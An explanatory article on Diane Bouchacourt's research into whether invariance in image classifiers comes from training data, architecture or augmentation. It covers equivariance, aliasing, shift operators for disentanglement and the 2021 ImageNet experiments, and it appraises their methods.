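# Diane Bouchacourt on whether invariance in vision models comes from data or architecture

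## Invariance and its three possible sources

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "bus" or "terrier", to a picture. Pictures of the same kind of object can differ in ways that don't affect the correct label, such as the object's position, distance, lighting or orientation. These are called factors of variation. A classifier is invariant to a factor if changing that factor doesn't change its output. A classifier that lacks an invariance can score well on ordinary photographs and still fail on an upside-down bus. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes partly from their design and partly from training on labelled examples, so an invariance could come from either.

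Diane Bouchacourt, Mark Ibrahim and Ari Morcos, three researchers at Facebook AI Research, argued in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) that classifiers learn to ignore changes such as a shift or a different brightness mainly from the variation already present in their training images. In their view, the network's architecture makes little difference to most invariances, and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) adds only slightly to what the original images provide.

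Bouchacourt finished a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford in 2017. In April 2025 she was a research scientist in Montreal at FAIR, the same laboratory after its parent company became Meta. The newest paper listed under her name in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is from the 2025 ICLR conference. She says she aims to give models the ability to generalise to natural variations of the world, which she thinks even the best models crucially lack. All of the work is joint, and Ibrahim has co-authored most of her papers since 2021. A coin flip helped settle the order of names on the paper about invariance.

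### Invariance and equivariance

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and the last layer turns its input into a score for every label. The list that reaches the last layer is the image's embedding. Write f(x) for the embedding of an image x, and T for a transformation of images, say a shift of ten pixels to the right. The network is equivariant to T if some fixed operation T′ on embeddings satisfies

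f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) for every image x.

Shifting the picture and then computing its embedding gives the same result as computing the embedding and then applying T′. Invariance is the special case in which T′ is the identity, the operation that changes nothing, so f(T(x)) = f(x). Suppose an embedding had two entries, the object's horizontal position and its width. Shifting the picture ten pixels to the right adds ten to the position and leaves the width unchanged. The pair is equivariant to the shift but not invariant, while the width alone is invariant.

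Equivariance is usually better than invariance for the inner layers of a network. Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that invariant features carry no information about their arrangement. If a layer discards the positions of the eyes and mouth, later layers can't use its output to check that they form a face.

Real networks satisfy these equations only roughly, so in practice researchers measure how far the embedding moves. This is a stricter test than checking whether the label changes, since an embedding can move considerably before a different label scores highest. The distance between two embeddings means little without something to compare it with, because a network that gave every image the same embedding would be perfectly invariant but useless.

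### Architecture, augmentation and data

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others. Bouchacourt and colleagues consider three kinds that could produce invariance: the architecture, data augmentation, and the choice of training images.

Convolution is the classic architectural bias for images. A filter is a small grid of weights, such as three by three. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products, and moves the filter by one place. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same at every position, a pattern that moves three pixels to the right produces the same high value three places to the right. Convolution is therefore equivariant to shifts, except at the edges.

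Pooling seems to be the only further step needed for invariance. It keeps the maximum or average of the feature map and discards the position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace this expectation to Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s inspired modern convolutional networks. Fukushima held that shifting the input pattern would not affect the response of the neocognitron's final layer.

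The standard convolutional model is the residual network, or ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Each block of layers in a ResNet computes a correction and adds it to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

A vision transformer (ViT) has much less image structure built in than a convolutional network. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a tag for its position, and combines the patches by attention, which computes how much each patch should contribute to updating every other. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. At the start of training, the position tags hold no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to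 learn it. If a trained ViT's output changes as little as a ResNet's when the image is shifted, that invariance must come largely from something other than convolution.

Data augmentation is one possible source of invariance. The training code alters each image at random and keeps its label. The usual method, Random Resized Crop, cuts a patch of random size and position from the image and resizes it, so over many passes the network receives the same object, such as a dog, at many positions and sizes. Augmentation is limited to changes that code can make to pixels. Code can easily shift, zoom or brighten a photograph of a dog, but no simple edit will show the dog's far side.

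Collections of photographs contain that kind of variation even when nobody planned it. ImageNet, the usual test bed, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and the images in a class differ in pose, lighting and background at once. Because they share a label, training pushes the network to ignore whatever varies among them.

Results from 2020 already suggested that enough data could substitute for architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet alone were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. After pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers approached or beat the best convolutional networks, and the team concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". But their experiments measured accuracy, and a network can be accurate without being invariant.

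### Why convolution does not guarantee invariance

The argument that convolution and pooling produce invariance has a gap, because most convolutional networks subsample their feature maps to save computation. If a filter yields the feature map (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), for example, the network might keep only every second value.

| | Full feature map | Maximum | Every second value, from the first | Maximum |
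|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Shifted by one place | (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |

When the pattern moved by one place, the pooled value fell by half. Without subsampling, the maximum is 2 both times. The drop is an example of aliasing, which happens when samples are too far apart to capture the detail in a signal. The samples then misrepresent that detail, and the error depends on where they fall. Wheels appear to spin backwards in films because of aliasing in time rather than space.

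Average pooling would have helped here, because both subsampled maps add up to 2, but it does not help in general. A filter that responds only when the pattern sits exactly under its centre might produce the sharper map (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Subsampling this gives (0, 1, 0), but after a shift of one place it gives (0, 0, 0), and the pattern is lost. Azulay and Weiss prove that the sum stays the same under shifts if the full map can be rebuilt from the samples by interpolation. By the classical sampling theorem, that requires at least two samples per cycle of the highest frequency in the map. Networks also subsample repeatedly, and the factors multiply. In InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, the combined factor is 60, so exact invariance can be expected only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one possible shift in 3,600.

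The textbook remedy is to blur before subsampling, and Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added this step to standard networks. In Zhang's small example, taking the maximum of each successive pair in the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but shifting the signal by one place first gives (1, 1, 1, 1). With a blur before the subsampling, the results are (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which still differ but are much closer to each other. On ImageNet, Zhang checked how often a 50-layer ResNet gave the same label to two shifted versions of an image. The strongest blur raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6. Accuracy also rose slightly, which Zhang had not expected.

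Blurring only partly solves the problem because networks are not linear. Between convolutions, they set values below a threshold to zero, which can create new sharp edges after the blur has removed the old ones. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a signal and its shifted copy become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0) after blurring and subsampling. Both sum to 8. A threshold of 5 then sets every value in the first to zero but keeps the 6 in the second, so the sums become 0 and 6.

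### Failures on small shifts and rotations

The effect is large enough to matter on photographs. Azulay and Weiss took six pretrained convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet images and moved or rescaled each image by a single pixel, a change no person would notice. When they shrank the image and placed it on a larger black canvas, the top label changed in up to about 30 per cent of cases. With training-style crops, the figure for a 50-layer ResNet was 6 or 14 per cent, depending on the software package the network came from.

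The difference between canvas and crop bears on the 2021 claim. Random crops in training had presented each image at many positions, yet the networks had become invariant only for images that resembled the training set. ImageNet's photographers centre their subjects. Almost all of its Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the face in the middle. A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the predicted label for test images very like the training images, but it did so nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical ones, and Zhang's blurring reduced that only to about 20 per cent. Full invariance appeared only in a network with no subsampling, which Azulay and Weiss could train on CIFAR-10 because its images are only 32 pixels wide. All the ImageNet networks had trained with crops, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the crops from that of the photographs.

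Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured the worst-case accuracy of image classifiers. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to roughly a tenth of its size, in 775 combinations, and counted the classifier as right only if it answered correctly every time. A ResNet's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76 to 31 per cent under this strict standard. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training raised the worst-case figure to only 34 per cent, and the best of their stronger remedies raised it to 56. Even a single random rotation and shift, which is closer to what a camera in ordinary use would produce, lowered classifiers' accuracy by up to 30 per cent on some tasks.

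### Building the symmetry in

One response to such failures is to design a network for which the guarantee does hold, and to extend it beyond shifts. Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. For example, a filter for vertical edges responds weakly after a quarter turn makes those edges horizontal. Cohen and Welling therefore apply each filter in all four quarter-turn orientations at every position, so that a quarter turn of the image only rearranges the feature maps. This property comes from the arithmetic of the layers, so it holds before training and for both typical and untypical images. Their network had an error rate of 2.28 per cent on a standard set of rotated handwritten digits, which was the best result at the time.

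The other attraction of built-in equivariance is that it shrinks the space of functions training has to choose from, as Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. A network that treats all quarter turns alike does not need examples of sideways sevens to recognize them as sevens. Esteves (2020) notes in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* that equivariant networks have worked with fewer examples and smaller models, especially on tasks where objects appear in arbitrary rotations.

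This requires the designer to know the transformation beforehand and be able to write it down exactly. That is easy for quarter turns of a pixel grid but not for the pose of a photographed dog, because turning the dog reveals surfaces that the original picture does not show. Choosing the wrong transformation also reduces accuracy, since a digit classifier that is invariant to half turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9. Azulay and Weiss suspect that even full invariance to shifts may lower accuracy on datasets with a strong photographer's bias.

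Bouchacourt and colleagues say that provably invariant models are little used at large scale because they require this prior knowledge. Methods that try to discover a dataset's symmetries automatically would remove that requirement, but researchers had tested them mostly on synthetic or artificially altered images. When Bouchacourt's team tried one of these methods, Augerino, on ImageNet, it struggled to find useful augmentations that combined several transformations.

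## Disentanglement with operators that act on the whole representation

A network could learn how a transformation changes its embeddings from examples, such as pairs of pictures showing an object before and after it is rotated, even if the designer cannot write the transformation down. The result would be easiest to use if each factor of variation had its own part of the embedding. For pictures of dogs, some entries would hold only the pose, others only the colour and others only the breed. Researchers call this aim disentanglement and usually pursue it by reserving a subspace, a fixed set of dimensions, for each factor.

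Before the paper on invariance, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny argued in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (2021) that confining each transformation to its own part of the embedding cannot work exactly, even for shifts and rotations. They proposed letting each transformation act on the whole embedding instead.

### How separate subspaces fail in practice

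The team worked with autoencoders, which have an encoder that turns an image into an embedding and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the embedding. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also adds noise to the embeddings during training and penalises them for differing from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Some variants strengthen or adjust this penalty to encourage the model to represent different factors in different entries of the embedding.

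The researchers first trained a VAE and two variants on handwritten 4s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, with each 4 rotated to ten evenly spaced angles. They then changed one entry of an embedding at a time and decoded the results. In all three models, changing one particular entry mostly just rotated the 4. When the training set contained all ten digits, no entry rotated a digit without also altering its shape. Rotation could still have been confined to a few directions that each combined several entries, so the team looked for the directions in which the embeddings varied most. They found that rotating a digit moved its embedding in many directions.

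A second model had much more help. It trained on pairs of images with a known angle between them, and a fixed operator rotated the first two entries of the embedding by that angle and left the others unchanged, so only the encoder and decoder were learned. The model handled some digits but failed on others. On a set of 2,000 simple shapes, each made of lines between five random points, it often produced a generic shape instead of the one it was given. Bouchacourt and her co-authors could not rule out that a larger model trained for longer would do better, but they proved that it would never be perfect.

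### Why exact separation is impossible

An image of three pixels in a row can be shifted cyclically, so that a pixel leaving one end returns at the other. The image (2, 5, 1) becomes (1, 2, 5), then (5, 1, 2), then itself again. With separate subspaces, one part of the embedding holds only the position in this cycle and the other holds only which image is being shifted. The position part must therefore use the same three values for every image, or it would also encode which image is being shifted. But the black image (0, 0, 0) is the same after every shift, so the embedding would have to give three position values to one input, which a function cannot do.

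Theorem 1 of the paper extends this result to any finite group of transformations and any number of pixels, provided the encoder is continuous. A group is a set of transformations that one can undo and combine without leaving the set. One can see why the theorem holds by gradually fading an image without symmetries into its shifted copy. Every blend along the way is also a possible image, so the encoder must assign it one of the allowed position values. These values are separate points, and a continuous encoder cannot jump between them. The position value must therefore be the same at the end of the fade as at the start, even though the two images are at different positions in the cycle.

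An equilateral triangle shows where the encoder has to be discontinuous. Rotating the triangle by 120 degrees gives the same image. If one corner has a faint mark, the rotation moves the mark to another corner, which hardly changes the pixels, but the position part of the embedding has to change by a third of a full rotation. However faint the mark is, the two embeddings stay a fixed distance apart. The same problem arises near every image that has a symmetry under the transformation.

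The theorem concerns exact separation, without loss of information, over all possible images. Photographs are a small subset of these, and a half-faded blend of two photographs is not normally among them. A continuous network can change steeply in the gaps between the images it has to handle, so the theorem does not rule out a good approximation on a limited dataset, as with the 4s.

Later methods have kept pose and identity apart by dealing with symmetry directly. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (2022) ideally separates the two without loss, but assumes that every transformation, other than the one that does nothing, changes how an object looks. *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption by letting the network output a set of possible poses. A stool that looks the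 same after every quarter turn gets four angles instead of one. This removes the conflict for perfectly symmetric objects, but a faint mark on one leg still reduces the correct answers from four to one, so an exact encoder's output would still have to change abruptly.

### The shift operator

Bouchacourt and her co-authors redefined disentanglement so that each factor needs its own operator but not its own entries in the embedding. The encoder must be equivariant, and every operator may alter every entry. This definition also accommodates transformations whose order matters, such as a rotation and a shift. Operators confined to separate subspaces cannot represent such a pair, because they give the same result in either order.

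The new definition is much easier to satisfy. Even raw pixels meet it if the encoder changes nothing and the operator is the image transformation itself. The more useful contribution is a specific operator that the designer can fix before training, knowing only how many steps the transformation takes to return an image to its original state.

If that number is K, the shift operator divides the embedding into blocks of K entries. It represents k steps of the transformation by moving every entry k places along its block and wrapping the last ones round to the front. With K = 3, one step turns the block (p, q, r) into (r, p, q). The black image is no longer a problem, because an embedding of zeros stays the same when its entries move. For the triangle with a faint mark, the three entries of each block are nearly equal, so turning the triangle changes the embedding only slightly.

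The choice of operator follows from linear algebra. Suppose the encoder is an invertible matrix W. Let φₖ be the matrix that carries out k steps on the pixels, and ψₖ the operator that does so on the embedding. Equivariance requires

Wφₖ = ψₖW, and therefore φₖ = W⁻¹ψₖW.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Multiplying by W⁻¹ on one side and W on the other does not change the trace, so φₖ and ψₖ must have the same trace for every k. For finite groups, equal traces for every k also guarantee that a suitable W exists.

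An illustration that is not from the paper uses images of six pixels, in two rows of three, shifted cyclically along the rows. Each pixel that stays in place adds 1 to the trace of φₖ, and each pixel that moves adds 0. The alternative subspace operator rotates two dimensions by 120 degrees per step and leaves four fixed. The rotation contributes 2 cos 120° = −1 to its trace, and the fixed dimensions contribute 4.

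| Steps | Trace on the pixels | Trace of the shift operator | Trace of the subspace operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Therefore, no invertible linear encoder can use the subspace operator. To fill the operator's four fixed dimensions, the encoder would need four independent weighted sums of the pixels that do not change under a shift. There are only two, the total brightness of each row. A nonlinear encoder could compute other unchanged quantities, such as the sum of the squared values in a row, so the trace argument does not apply to it. The shift operator fits the pixels without any encoding, since they already lie in blocks of three.

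The argument requires a transformation that moves every pixel. Cyclic shifts do this exactly, but image rotations do it only approximately because the centre stays in place.

### Tests on shapes and digits

Bouchacourt and colleagues tested the operator on the 2,000 shapes and on MNIST digits, all 28 pixels wide, with a single linear layer as the encoder. The model had to encode an image, apply the operator to the embedding and decode the transformed image. In one version, it also had to estimate the number of steps between the two images by comparing their embeddings. The table gives the mean squared errors on test images, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

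| Images and transformations | Subspace operator | Shift operator | Shift operator, steps withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 10 rotations | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Shapes, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
| Shapes, 10 vertical shifts | 0.0353 | 0.0052 | 0.0115 |
| Digits, 10 rotations | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Shapes, 25 two-dimensional shifts | not tested | 0.0047 | not tested |
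| Shapes, 4 rotations combined with 25 shifts | not tested | 0.0049 | not tested |
| Shapes, 5 rotations combined with 25 shifts | not tested | 0.0021 | not tested |

The shift operator's error was about a hundredth of the subspace operator's for rotated shapes and about a seventh for shifted shapes. But this comparison used a linear encoder, which favours the shift operator because the trace argument rules out the subspace operator in that case. The subspace operator's earlier failure with a nonlinear encoder is fairer evidence against it.

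For combined transformations, the team applied one shift operator after another, with a learned linear layer between them. The errors stayed low, but without a subspace model for comparison, they do not show an advantage over that approach. With five rotations, the combined transformations lack the group structure that the theory assumes, because rotating a whole-pixel shift by 72 degrees does not give another whole-pixel shift. Yet the error was less than half of that with four rotations, so a low error is weak evidence that a model has recovered the group's exact structure.

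The experiments used tiny images whose contents wrapped around at the edges. The operator handles finite cycles and combinations of them. The model needs pairs of transformed images for training, even when it is not given the number of steps. The theory does not cover rotating a solid object in depth, because this hides some surfaces. It also does not cover local deformations, such as a dog bending its leg, or scenes in which several objects move separately.

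### From toy images towards photographs

Ibrahim, Bouchacourt and Morcos (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Learning with Lie Groups*, moved from fixed cycles to continuous transformations. A Lie group is a continuous family of transformations, such as the rotations by every possible angle. The team represented each transformation of the embedding as

g = exp(t₁L₁ + … + t_dL_d),

where exp is the matrix exponential. The matrices L are the same for all images, and the numbers t say how far to go along each of them. The model learns the matrices during training, while a small network estimates t from the embeddings of two pictures of the same object. Nobody has to specify the transformation, but the model still trains on transformed pairs.

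The researchers added this operator to a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and trained it on computer-rendered objects, half of which changed pose. The operator raised accuracy on familiar objects in new poses from 53.0 to 66.7 per cent, and on unfamiliar objects in varied poses from 30.7 to 41.0. After further training on ImageNet, it raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 63.61 to 67.55 per cent, and on randomly rotated versions from 34.50 to 37.12. It did not make the model less sensitive to rotation in photographs, as the loss of accuracy from rotation grew slightly, from 29.1 to 30.4 percentage points.

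Deny returned to the shift operator in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026). Dinh and Deny trained classifiers on digits rotated by at most 72 degrees and tested them on larger rotations. Accuracy rose from 25 to 32 per cent without an operator to about 86 per cent with the shift operator, even though the classifier was not told the angle. An operator learned from scratch did about as well. They note that nobody has yet shown such methods to work beyond the training range on large, complex datasets, and they leave open which layer of a deep network the operator should act on.

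Other researchers have kept a separate coordinate for each factor but changed the shape of the space it lies in. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, so a straight axis has to cut the circle somewhere. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, found that the best single entry of a VAE variant covered only part of the hue circle. It removed 67 per cent of the uncertainty about an object's hue, against 89 per cent for a coordinate on a cone-shaped grid. The cone suits these images because changing the hue alters more pixels on a large object than on a small one. If the object shrinks to nothing, every hue gives the same black image, much as all shifts of the black three-pixel image are identical. Gupta and her co-authors supplied the cone by hand, for synthetic images with two varying factors.

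Giving the embedding space the right shape does not guarantee success. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained a VAE whose embeddings lay on a circle, using pictures of a rotating L-shaped block and three random starting points. In two runs the encoder's path crossed itself in a figure of eight, which broke the circle of angles into pieces, and only the third run produced an unbroken circle. Esmaeili and colleagues proved that training in infinitely small steps cannot undo such a crossing as long as different angles keep different embeddings.

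The researchers trained these operators on pairs of images that they knew showed the same object under a transformation. But two ImageNet photographs of terriers usually show different dogs in different places, and it remained unclear whether a shift, a rotation or a learned operator could describe the differences between them, even approximately.

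## The ImageNet experiments of 2021

In the paper on invariance, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos moved from known pairs to networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They began with Random Resized Crop because the success of this augmentation might show which transformations matter.

### What Random Resized Crop contributes

Random Resized Crop cuts out a patch covering between 8 and 100 per cent of the image's area. Resizing the patch can make an object up to 12.5 times larger in area, and the patch's random position shifts the object. To separate the two effects, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet (ResNet18) with augmentations that changed only position or only scale. They trained five networks for each augmentation and tested them all on plain centre crops. The last column of the table gives each augmentation's share of the 6.56 points that Random Resized Crop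 adds.

| Training images | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre crop (no augmentation) | 63.49 | 0% |
| Centre crop of random size | 67.84 | 66% |
| Fixed-size crop from a random place | 67.93 | 68% |
| Random shift of up to 30% | 69.14 | 86% |
| Random shift of up to 30%, then centre crop of random size | 69.30 | 89% |
| Random Resized Crop | 70.05 | 100% |

Shifts of up to 30 per cent recovered 5.65 of the 6.56 points, or about 86 per cent. The team concluded that shifts account for most of the benefit, which surprised them because a convolutional network should need little help with shifts. Combining the two methods supports this conclusion, since adding random scale to shifts gained only 0.16 points, while adding shifts to random scale gained 1.46.

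The two simpler crops differ by 0.09 points, about the size of the statistical error, so they are not evidence that shift matters more than scale. The difference may be small because the fixed-size crop hardly moves the object. It cuts 224 pixels from an image whose shorter side is 256, so the crop can move at most 16 pixels from the centre along that side.

The 86 per cent also depends on shifting the photograph before cropping it. The team got that figure by shifting the whole photograph and then taking the centre crop. When they cropped first, accuracy reached only 67.08 per cent, recovering about 55 per cent of the gain. This is probably because shifting first brings in parts of the photograph that the centre crop would have removed, whereas shifting afterwards can only push things out of the frame. Some of the benefit credited to shifts may therefore come from the extra picture content.

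Accuracy also depends on how often each patch size occurs. When the researchers kept the range of 8 to 100 per cent but made small patches much more common, accuracy fell to 63.74 per cent, almost as low as with no augmentation. With this change, objects looked far larger in training than in testing. An augmentation can evidently raise or lower accuracy for reasons other than the invariance a model learns from it.

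Augerino, which learns its own augmentations, raised accuracy to 67.22 per cent when it was limited to shifts. When it could also vary scale, its best setting used little except horizontal shifts and did worse than the shifts-only version, even though it could have left scale unused.

### Comparing trained and untrained networks

To measure invariance itself, the team compared embeddings. Their score for an image and a transformation is

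(b − d) / b,

where d is the distance between the embeddings of the image and its transformed copy, and b is the distance between the embeddings of one image and a transformed copy of another, chosen at random. They used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If shifting a picture of a dog moves its embedding by 0.1, and unrelated pictures are 0.5 apart, the score is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8. Full invariance gives 1. A score of 0 means that the shifted dog is as far from the original as an unrelated picture would be.

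The researchers computed this score at increasing strengths of each transformation for five networks: a trained and an untrained ViT, an untrained ResNet18, and ResNet18s trained with and without augmentation. An untrained network has random weights, so any invariance it has does not come from images. Comparing the untrained ResNet18 with the one trained without augmentation shows what training on the original photographs adds, and comparing the two trained ResNet18s shows what the crops and flips add.

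| Transformation | Effect of training | Further effect of augmentation in ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | more invariance | slightly more |
| Changes of appearance, such as fewer colours | more invariance | no clear effect |
| Zooming in | same average, less spread | hardly any |
| Rotation | less invariance | no clear effect |
| Shear (slanting the image) | less invariance | no clear effect |

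Only the first two rows fit the simple claim that invariance comes from training on data. For scale, Bouchacourt and colleagues put question marks in their summary of the findings. In a separate test, they zoomed in on the test images, and accuracy began to fall at the smallest zooms even for networks trained with Random Resized Crop. Their training had included much larger zooms, so these networks were at best partly invariant to scale.

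A weakness of the score is that it can rise with training even if the embedding becomes no less sensitive to transformations. For example, if a shift moves an untrained network's embedding by 0.02 and unrelated images are 0.05 apart, the score is 0.6. If training raises these distances to 0.1 and 0.5, the score rises to 0.8, although the shift now moves the embedding five times as far. The ratio is arguably what matters for classification, since a shift does little harm if it is small relative to the differences between images. But classification training pushes different classes apart, and that alone could raise the score for many transformations. This effect cannot explain all the results, since the scores for rotation and shear fell.

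Augmentation raised ResNet18's accuracy by more than six points but increased its invariance scores only slightly. The experiments do not show whether the small gain in invariance caused most of the improvement in accuracy, or whether most of it came from something else, such as making it harder for the network to memorise its training images.

Contrary to the usual expectation, the ViT was more invariant to shifts than ResNet18 before training and slightly more invariant after it. Convolution did make the untrained ResNet18 equivariant to shifts, though not invariant to them. To test for equivariance, the team subtracted the embedding of each shifted image from that of the original and checked whether the differences pointed the same way for different images. They did so more than expected by chance in the untrained ResNet18, but not in the untrained ViT.

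This test detects only one kind of equivariance, in which a shift adds roughly the same list of numbers to every embedding. It could miss an operator that rearranges an embedding's entries, like the shift operator in the team's earlier work. It can also give false positives. The researchers found apparent equivariance to zooming out, which they attributed to the empty border around the shrunken picture. Shifting a picture also leaves an empty strip, which might explain part of the result for shifts.

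### Which transformations relate images of the same class

If training on photographs produces invariance, the invariances a network learns should match the ways in which photographs of a class differ. To find those ways, the team took two images x₁ and x₂ from one class, transformed the second, and measured whether the pair became more similar:

change = [sim(f(x₁), f(T(x₂))) − sim(f(x₁), f(x₂))] / sim(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

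Here sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. If two terrier photographs have a similarity of 0.50 and brightening the second raises it to 0.52, the change is +4 per cent. If brightening raises the similarity for most terrier pairs, terrier photographs probably vary in brightness.

Bouchacourt and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of images from each class and a ResNet18 trained without augmentation. They took most of their candidate transformations from AutoAugment, a program that searches for useful augmentations. About half of the candidates changed an image's geometry, and the rest changed its appearance. No single transformation helped across all classes. The best one, reducing the number of colours, raised similarity by an average of 0.02 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. When the team chose the best transformation separately for each class, similarity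 rose by an average of 3.36 per cent.

Of these best transformations, 78 per cent altered appearance and 22 per cent altered geometry. When the researchers allowed only geometric candidates, leaving the image alone was best for 64 per cent of classes. But rotation worked well for velvet, wool and handkerchiefs, which makes sense because cloth has no usual way up. The transformations tended to rank in a similar order for classes with related meanings.

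These figures probably overstate how well the best transformations fit. The paper describes only one sample of pairs per class, so the team appears to have chosen and scored each transformation on the same pairs. If fifty transformations had no effect, and chance made each one's average differ from zero by about 1 per cent, the best of the fifty would still show a rise of about 2 per cent. With 1,000 pairs the chance error is probably smaller, but the bias always favours choosing a transformation for each class over choosing one for all classes. Leaving the image unchanged was also an option, so no class's best score could be negative. The differences between classes are unlikely to be only noise, because noise would not give velvet and wool the same preference.

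The team then compared the two sets of results and found that transformations the network had become more invariant to during training were much more likely to rank among a class's top five. Bouchacourt and her co-authors took this as evidence that networks learn the invariances their data require.

The ranking method alone could produce some of this match. Most transformations made pairs less similar, so one that barely changed the embedding scored near zero and ranked above most others. Suppose again that photographs of two terriers have a similarity of 0.50. If brightness doesn't affect the embedding, brightening one photograph changes the similarity by 0 per cent. If rotating it lowers the similarity to 0.40, the change is −20 per cent. Brightness then ranks above rotation even if the two photographs were already equally bright. A fairer test would find the factors of variation without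 using a trained classifier's embeddings.

The researchers used a separate program to outline the main object in every training image. Objects varied considerably in size, covering roughly 31 to 74 per cent of the frame, but stayed close to the centre. Training nevertheless increased invariance to shifts more than to scale, the opposite of what would be expected if invariance simply followed variation in the data. One possible explanation is that the outlines record only the position of the whole object. Parts such as a terrier's ear can appear in many places within the outline, which also exposes the network to shifts. The researchers say that the role of scale remains unclear.

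### Classes that augmentation harms

If classes vary in different ways, an augmentation that treats them all alike should suit some better than others. On average, 12.3 per cent of classes had lower accuracy with Random Resized Crop than without it. "Cassette player" lost the most, at 22 points, followed by "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, at 21.2. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so 22 points is 11 photographs, and many of the smaller losses could be chance. But these two classes lost accuracy in all 25 comparisons between augmented and unaugmented networks. The team looked for a trait that the harmed classes shared and found none. Giving each class its own augmentation did not noticeably improve accuracy.

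Bouchacourt returned to the problem in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), written with Kirichenko, Ibrahim and other colleagues. They trained 50-layer ResNets with crops of different strengths and checked the predictions against both the original labels and a second set, for which human annotators had accepted every plausible answer. For each class, they compared the best accuracy at any strength with the accuracy at the strongest setting, which is also the most common. Under the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points, compared with only 37 under the fuller labels, where no class lost more than 11. Much of the reported harm therefore came from the labels. For example, ImageNet has two classes of maillot that are practically indistinguishable, and stronger cropping often just changed which label of such a pair the network predicted.

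The rest of the harm came from real confusions between classes, which explains why the harmed classes had no obvious feature in common. A small crop from a photograph of a car may contain only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. A crop from a picture labelled "academic gown" may likewise contain only the flat graduation cap. About half of the confusions among the worst-affected classes involved closely related objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. About a tenth involved unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

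This diagnosis suggested cropping images of cars less heavily, without changing how images of wheels were cropped. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced the augmentation for 50 classes that the model often predicted by mistake. Accuracy on the 50 classes most harmed by augmentation rose from 53.9 to 56.3 per cent, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Removing augmentation from the harmed classes, as earlier researchers had tried, lowered their accuracy to 43.0 per cent. So the right amount of augmentation for a class depends on what its crops might be mistaken for, as well as on how its own images vary.

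### What the design can and cannot establish

Bouchacourt and her colleagues trained every ResNet18 on the same ImageNet photographs, so they did not directly test the claim in the 2021 paper's title, that invariance stems from variations in data. Their experiments did show that augmentation added little to ResNet18's invariance scores, and that training added more for shifts and changes of appearance. But training involves labels, a loss function that rewards correct answers, and a procedure for adjusting the weights, as well as images. The researchers credited the images largely by elimination, after finding that architecture and augmentation explained little. A direct test requires training the same network on image collections that differ in how much a single factor varies, as other researchers later did.

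The best indirect evidence for their view that invariance comes from data is that training lowered invariance to rotation while raising the other invariances. If training made networks more invariant in general, invariance to rotation should have risen too. Most photographs are taken the right way up, so a network trained on them sees few tilted objects, and we would expect its rotation invariance to fall if the images were responsible.

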